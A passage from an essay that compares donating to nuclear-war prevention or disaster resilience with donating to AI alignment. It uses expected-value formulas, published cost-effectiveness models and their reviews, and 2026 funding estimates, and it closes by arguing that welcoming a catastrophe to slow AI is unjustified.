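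Even a complete archive would not pass on everything researchers know. A commenter on *Preserving and continuing alignment research* doubted that newcomers could learn experienced researchers' intuitions from documents, and thought that keeping the researchers alive might matter just as much. The plan includes havens near farmland or fishing grounds, where researchers could shelter and continue their work. These would cost much more than film, and people would need to be living there before the disaster. Researchers could preserve some of their skill more cheaply by recording their failed experiments and how they chose what to try next, which published papers often leave out.

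## Estimating the net effect and comparing ways to spend money

To compare the nuclear group with the alignment group, the donor has to combine these effects into one figure. For a catastrophe that happens before AGI, four numbers are enough:

- c is the chance that the catastrophe happens before AGI, which depends mostly on timelines.
- u is the chance that civilisation never recovers from it.
- r₁ is AI risk if the catastrophe happens and civilisation recovers.
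- r₀ is AI risk if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

After the catastrophe, humanity either fails to recover, which is an existential catastrophe in itself, or recovers and later faces the risk from AI. Its total risk is then u + (1 − u)r₁, compared with r₀ if the catastrophe never happens. Preventing the catastrophe for certain therefore lowers existential risk by:

c × [u + (1 − u)r₁ − r₀]

Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening before AGI, civilisation has a 2% chance of never recovering from it, and AI risk without the war is 10%. If the war leaves behind hostile governments and weaker safety groups, AI risk after recovery might be 12%. The war would then raise existential risk by 3.76 percentage points, so removing the 5% chance of it happening would lower existential risk by 0.19 points. If the war instead slows AI enough to give safety researchers more useful time, AI risk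 after recovery might be 8%. Preventing the war would then raise existential risk by about 0.01 points.

The table shows the benefit of preventing the war, in percentage points, with c at 5% and r₀ at 10%.

| AI risk after recovery (r₁) | Recovery certain | 2% chance of no recovery | 10% chance of no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −0.20 | −0.11 | +0.27 |
| 8% | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.36 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.09 | +0.45 |
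| 12% | +0.10 | +0.19 | +0.54 |
| 15% | +0.25 | +0.34 | +0.68 |

With a 2% chance of no recovery, the benefit of preventing the war changes sign when r₁ is about 8.2%. Nobody can estimate r₁ to within a percentage point, so for much of the plausible range we can't tell whether the benefit is positive. If the chance of no recovery is as high as 10%, preventing the war reduces existential risk whatever happens to AI risk afterwards.

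Even in the more favourable case, where r₁ is 12%, only 0.10 of the 0.19 points come from the change in AI risk, and the other 0.09 come from the chance that civilisation never recovers. A donor who finds the nuclear group attractive on these numbers is relying almost as much on Beckstead's older concern about recovery as on the protection of AI safety work.

No single gift is certain to prevent a war. If $1 million to the nuclear group cut the chance of war by a thousandth, from 5% to 4.995%, existential risk would fall by about 1.9 in a million. The alignment group could match that by cutting AI risk from 10% to 9.9998%. In general, when r₁ is 12%, the nuclear group has to remove about 53 times as large a share of the chance of war as the alignment group does of AI risk to have the same effect. If c is 1% instead of 5%, the ratio is more than 250. The formula also leaves out wars after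 AGI, which would add rerun risk.

### An early estimate on LessWrong

People were attempting such estimates when the field was tiny. In an early LessWrong thread about donating to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, one participant guessed that preventing nuclear war would reduce existential risk by 0.1% to 1%. Another pointed out that this figure is the product of three probabilities:

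1. A nuclear war happens.
2. The war prevents a good outcome from advanced technology that humanity would otherwise have reached.
3. Humanity would otherwise have reached that good outcome.

If the first is one in five and the third is one in four, their product is one in twenty, so the original guess implies a chance of between 2% and 20% for the second. The second participant thought the low end, and perhaps the high end, could turn out to be close to a best estimate. The example with r₁ at 12% implies about 4%, because the war removes 3.76 percentage points from a 90% chance of a good outcome.

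The second participant also thought there was a substantial chance that the net effect was negative. The first replied that there could still be a good case for prevention. If the odds are 2 to 1 that preventing the war reduces risk, and the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the expected benefit is 2/3 − 1/3, or a third of what it would be if prevention were certain to reduce risk, which is still roughly the same order of magnitude.

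That works only if the harm and the benefit are the same size. If the possible harm were twice the possible benefit, 2 to 1 odds in favour of a benefit would give an expected value of zero.

The second participant added that each measure prevents only certain kinds of nuclear war, so a particular measure might increase existential risk even if preventing nuclear war reduces it on average. For example, better early-warning systems mostly prevent accidental wars, while a settlement over Taiwan would prevent a war that could cut off the supply of AI chips. Such a war might slow AI more than most wars would, but it would also leave the two leading AI powers as enemies. A donor should therefore estimate r₁ for the wars that a group is likely to prevent.

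The person who made the original estimate was not ready to donate based on it. They thought their confidence was so unstable that it would be better to learn more than to give to a nuclear charity straight away.

### Preparing for the loss of industry

Denkenberger and colleagues made a far more detailed comparison in 2021. They asked how much a dollar spent preparing for the loss of electricity and industry would improve the long-run future, compared with a dollar spent on AI safety. The loss might come from an extreme solar storm, a cyber attack, a pandemic that kept workers at home, or nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere, which can destroy electronics across part of a continent.

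Strengthening the American grid alone against solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost roughly $20 billion. The plan under evaluation would cost about $30 million. It includes ten shortwave radio stations that can reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers with backup power, placed so that 80% of the world's people could reach one within a day on foot or by animal. People would hear over the radio that a plan existed and learn how to find clean water, make hand tools and hitch animals to cars. The rest of the money would pay for testing these instructions and helping governments plan where people should go.

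The model has two versions. The first mostly uses Denkenberger's estimates, along with a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The second uses estimates from Anders Sandberg, a co-author. The table gives the averages for a loss of nearly all the world's industry.

| Input | Version with the poll | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss each year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
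| Share of humanity's long-run potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that damage the plan would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Years the plan stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a rough estimate of the benefit. The plan saves about 0.5% of humanity's long-run potential in the version with the poll, and about 0.004% in Sandberg's. Per dollar, the benefit in the version with the poll is about 200 times larger. The largest disagreement is over how well the plan would work, which nobody has tested in a real disaster.

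The full model treats each input as a range. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times. The model also includes smaller disasters that destroy a tenth of the world's industry.

The poll is weak evidence. The audience answered after a presentation on the subject and could choose only from broad ranges. Half the audience chose the highest range, a loss of 10% to 100% of humanity's potential, and the model uses 30% for each of those answers.

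Denkenberger and colleagues compare the first dollar with the last by assuming logarithmic returns, meaning a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Less than $100,000 had gone directly to this work when they wrote, so the next dollar was worth about 300 times as much as the 30 millionth. They valued an additional dollar for AI safety at the point where the field had already received $3 billion. Assuming logarithmic returns therefore gives a small new field a large advantage over a bigger one.

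### Food without sunlight

The same four authors applied the method to nuclear winter, which could ruin harvests for years. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) considers preparing to produce food that depends less on sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

One version again uses Sandberg's estimates, and the other uses a survey sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, two of whom co-wrote the paper. On average, respondents thought a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-run potential, while Sandberg's figure was 7%. For a disaster that cut food production by 10%, the respondents' average was 13%, more than 400 times Sandberg's 0.03%.

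The paper calculates the value of AI safety work in four steps:

1. Two methods of estimating the existential risk from AI over a century average out at roughly 5%.
2. About 500 safety researchers will be at work when dangerous AI arrives, and doubling the total work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes.
3. One more researcher now achieves about 1.4 times the average and leads to 2.3 researchers in the end, counting the first.
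4. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

Multiplying these averages gives a reduction in existential risk of just under 2 in a million for each $1 million spent on AI safety. The 3% in the second step is a low guess. If doubling the work would prevent 30% of the bad outcomes instead, the same money would reduce the risk by ten times as much.

The table shows both papers' results. The "last dollar" is the one that completes the proposed programme, and the multiples compare average benefits.

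| Version | Next dollar, relative to AI safety | Last dollar, relative to AI safety | Chance that the last dollar beats AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of industry, with the poll | 5,000 times | 20 times | 88% |
| Loss of industry, Sandberg | 20 times | 0.05 times | 50% |
| Resilient foods, with the survey | 400 times | 6 times | 84% |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg | 100 times | 3 times | 93% |

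The last column can mislead a donor who wants to do the most good on average. In Sandberg's version for the loss of industry, the last dollar has an even chance of doing more good than AI safety but does only a twentieth as much good on average, because the model gives AI safety a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Similarly, a guaranteed $1 beats a one in ten chance of $100 nine times out of ten, but the gamble is worth $10 on average.

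The authors also have ties to the work they evaluate. They all do research on surviving the loss of industry, and nearly all the direct work on it came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that would be an obvious recipient of the money. They reply that two of the four have also published on AI safety and that one version of the 2021 model draws on outside opinions. These ties don't make the estimates wrong, but outside checks matter more than usual because the estimates are guesses about events that have never happened.

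### Outside reviews of the food model

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, asked three people to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100.

The reviewer who gave the paper 40 objected that it compares resilient foods with AI safety but never with doing nothing, so a mediocre food programme could look excellent only because the model's estimates for AI safety were pessimistic. This reviewer also questioned the logarithmic returns. If a food is useless until it is fully developed, spending brings no benefit until the final dollars complete the work. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success.

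The same reviewer thought it absurd that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, since factories and transport would also have to survive. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low. They also said they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to divert it from AI safety.

Another reviewer asked whether nuclear risk and AI risk were independent, as the model assumes. The authors replied that they expected many connections. For instance, a war could destroy chip factories or increase the pressure to use autonomous systems. They left these connections out because modelling them properly would have taken a long section of its own.

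Both papers estimate the damage from a catastrophe and the value of AI safety separately, then compare the two. The most important omission for our donor is that neither model includes the possibility that a war would bankrupt a safety group, delay AGI or start a race to build it. Some survey respondents may have had AI in mind when they said that war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential, but we can't tell how much of the 42% that accounts for. We therefore can't get r₁ from these models, or even tell whether it is higher or lower than r₀.

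Independent estimates are less favourable to resilient foods than those in the two papers. In 2026, an author of both papers cited one independent estimate in a comment on *Introducing Impact List*, a post about a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had estimated that a programme to test rapid food production would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk it removed, or $2.6 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. The median figure for AI safety in the two papers is $2.5 million, and the website's figure is $1.2 million.

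On those numbers, food preparation is either about as good as AI safety or half as good. But Buhl called the estimate extremely rough, and her 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion per 0.01 point. She also quoted Nuño Sempere, who strongly disagreed with ALLFED's estimates but found the case for having an organisation in this area relatively solid.

### How likely nuclear war is to cause extinction

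Vasco Grilo, who writes about how to compare causes, reached a very different conclusion. In 2024 he put the yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. He began with three numbers:

- a 1.31% chance each year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, based on a forecasting website
- a 4.22% chance that the war then leaves the world with too little food, from a simulation of how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere
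- a one in a million chance that such a shortage leads to extinction

These multiply to about 6 in 10 billion. Grilo also estimated the risk from the record of past wars, got a figure nearly 9,000 times lower, and took the geometric mean of the two.

He put the yearly risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000, or about 1.7 million times the nuclear figure. He also estimated that the world was spending 35 times as much on reducing nuclear risk as on reducing AI risk. From this he concluded that donors who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on AI.

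The third number is the weakest. Grilo took it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this is how long species last under ordinary conditions, but Grilo needed the chance of extinction during a worldwide famine. Another commenter thought 6 in a trillion far too confident for something so hard to model. If there is even a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000, decisions should use a figure of at least 1 in a million, about 170,000 times Grilo's estimate. Grilo replied that he had already allowed for unknown dangers, and that history gives little reason to expect a war to kill everyone.

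Even if Grilo is right about extinction, the donor's decision still depends on nuclear war's other effects on existential risk. A third commenter agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, but argued that most of its existential risk is indirect. A war that ruined the NATO economies and their chip supply could leave China to dominate AGI development and make a permanent dictatorship more likely. It could also lead states to release biological weapons. In the formula, extinction is only part of u. If u were zero and the war raised AI risk from 10% to 12%, preventing the war would still lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, vastly more than Grilo's estimate for extinction.

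Grilo accepted that these effects could be crucial and had been little studied. But he doubted that nuclear war was likely to lead to a permanent AI dictatorship, and suggested that the chance this century might be below 1 in 100 million. The commenter thought the chance was much higher, but still expected most donations to do more good if spent on other risks, and had favoured giving nuclear work less than 1% as much additional money as AI.

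### One gift for two aims

Grilo also doubted that the same donation could be best both for preventing deaths in a nuclear war and for making AI go well. Gregory Lewis warned about this kind of claim in his essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, he says that opera is best for that too. She has reason to suspect that he likes opera and is looking for arguments to support giving to it.

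The best option for one aim may not be the best for another, even if options that are good for one tend to be good for the other. Strong runners are often good at throwing, but the fastest runner in a large group is rarely the best thrower. Similarly, an organisation that is excellent at preventing nuclear war probably reduces AI risk somewhat, but it would be surprising if no AI safety organisation reduced it more.

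Lewis's warning applies to claims that one gift is best for each aim separately. A donor with two aims should add the benefits together, and the highest total may come from a group that is best at neither. Suppose a nuclear group scores 10 for saving lives and 2 for reducing AI risk, and an alignment group scores 1 and 10. A group that helps American and Chinese officials agree on both nuclear weapons and AI might score 8 and 7, which gives it the highest total even though it comes second on each aim.

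That total should include the benefit to people alive today. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* points out that nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters could kill billions of people, which is a reason to prevent them whatever their effect on the distant future. A donor who cares about those deaths can fund the nuclear group without a theory of how war would affect AI.

### Funding in 2026

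Money for AI safety has grown much faster than the two papers on disaster preparation assumed. By Manifund's count, thirteen funders will give about $2.4 billion in 2025 and 2026. This excludes governments and AI companies, so total spending will soon pass $3 billion if it hasn't already. If returns are logarithmic and the total reached $12 billion, another dollar for AI safety would be worth a quarter of what the papers assumed.

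AGI timelines have also shortened, which reduces the value of preparing for other disasters. In Sandberg's version of the food model, preparations stay useful for about 75 years, and the last dollar for resilient foods is worth 3 times as much as a dollar for AI safety. If only disasters in the next five years counted, because AGI would arrive by then, the benefit of preparing would be about a fifteenth as large. Quadrupling AI safety money and cutting the period to five years changes the ratio from 3 to 3 × 4 ÷ 15, or 0.8.

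In the comments on *Introducing Impact List*, the two papers' author argued that such changes roughly cancel out. AI safety will receive far more than $3 billion and there may be less time before AGI, but the war in Ukraine and advances in AI have raised the yearly risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This is plausible for the value of completing a large programme. The very large multiples for the next dollar are more clearly out of date, because the field is no longer almost unfunded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone gave ALLFED almost $2.9 million between 2019 and 2023. If resilient foods have now received $10 million instead of $1 million, the 400 in the table falls to about 40, before any adjustment for AI.

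Private money for preventing nuclear war has been shrinking. The MacArthur Foundation, once the biggest private funder, decided in 2020 to leave the field, and yearly donations to it fell from about $50 million to about $35 million. Some recent grants have been small. In 2025 a fund run by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $400,000 to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and one other organisation, according to Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026).

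This scarcity could make up for nuclear war's smaller effect on existential risk. The thirteen AI funders expect to give $1.85 billion this year, about 53 times what private donors were giving each year to reduce nuclear risk. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the money would remove the same share of either danger, and yearly spending is a fair guide to how much each field has received, then a dollar for the nuclear group would remove about 53 times as large a share of nuclear risk as a dollar for AI safety would remove of AI risk. When c is 5% and r₁ is 12%, that is just enough to make the two gifts equally good.

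This result depends on leaving out government spending. Governments may spend the equivalent of $1 billion a year on well-directed work to reduce nuclear risk, although this is a very rough guess. If that money has the same effect as donations, the alignment group does about 30 times as much good per dollar. If charities mostly do what governments won't pay for, such as criticising official plans, the private total is the better figure to use. A fair count would also include what governments and companies spend on AI safety, which would make the nuclear group compare better. And if r₁ is 8%, preventing war doesn't reduce existential risk, however little money the nuclear group has.

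### If a catastrophe would lower AI risk

Readers would not be justified in causing a war or a collapse, or in letting one happen when they could help prevent it, even if they conclude that it would be good for humanity because it would delay AI.

The deaths would be certain, while the benefit is a small change in an uncertain probability. In the example where r₁ is 8%, a war lowers existential risk by 0.16 percentage points. Even if every existential catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, this reduction would save about 13 million lives on average. If the war killed 500 million people, it would kill almost 40 times as many as it saved.

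Someone who gives enormous weight to future generations might still think the 0.16-point benefit is worth more than 500 million lives. But that benefit would disappear if AI risk after the war were 8.2% instead of 8%. A larger estimated benefit would take a larger error to cancel, but it would rest on the same guesses about how well safety research would survive and who would build AI afterwards, and nobody could undo the war if those guesses were wrong.

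People who welcomed a catastrophe would also damage the work they hoped to protect, because AI safety groups need the trust of governments, companies and the public. An official would have good reason to shut out a group that hoped for war, and other safety groups would probably lose access too. Anyone who thinks AI needs to slow down can openly argue for that, for example by asking governments to agree on limits to AI training.

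A donor can still choose the alignment group because it does more good per dollar. The nuclear group then goes without the gift, but the donor doesn't have to hope for a war and can support arms control in other ways, such as by voting for it. The estimate helps donors decide where to send the next $1 million, which is a much smaller decision than whether to let millions of people die.
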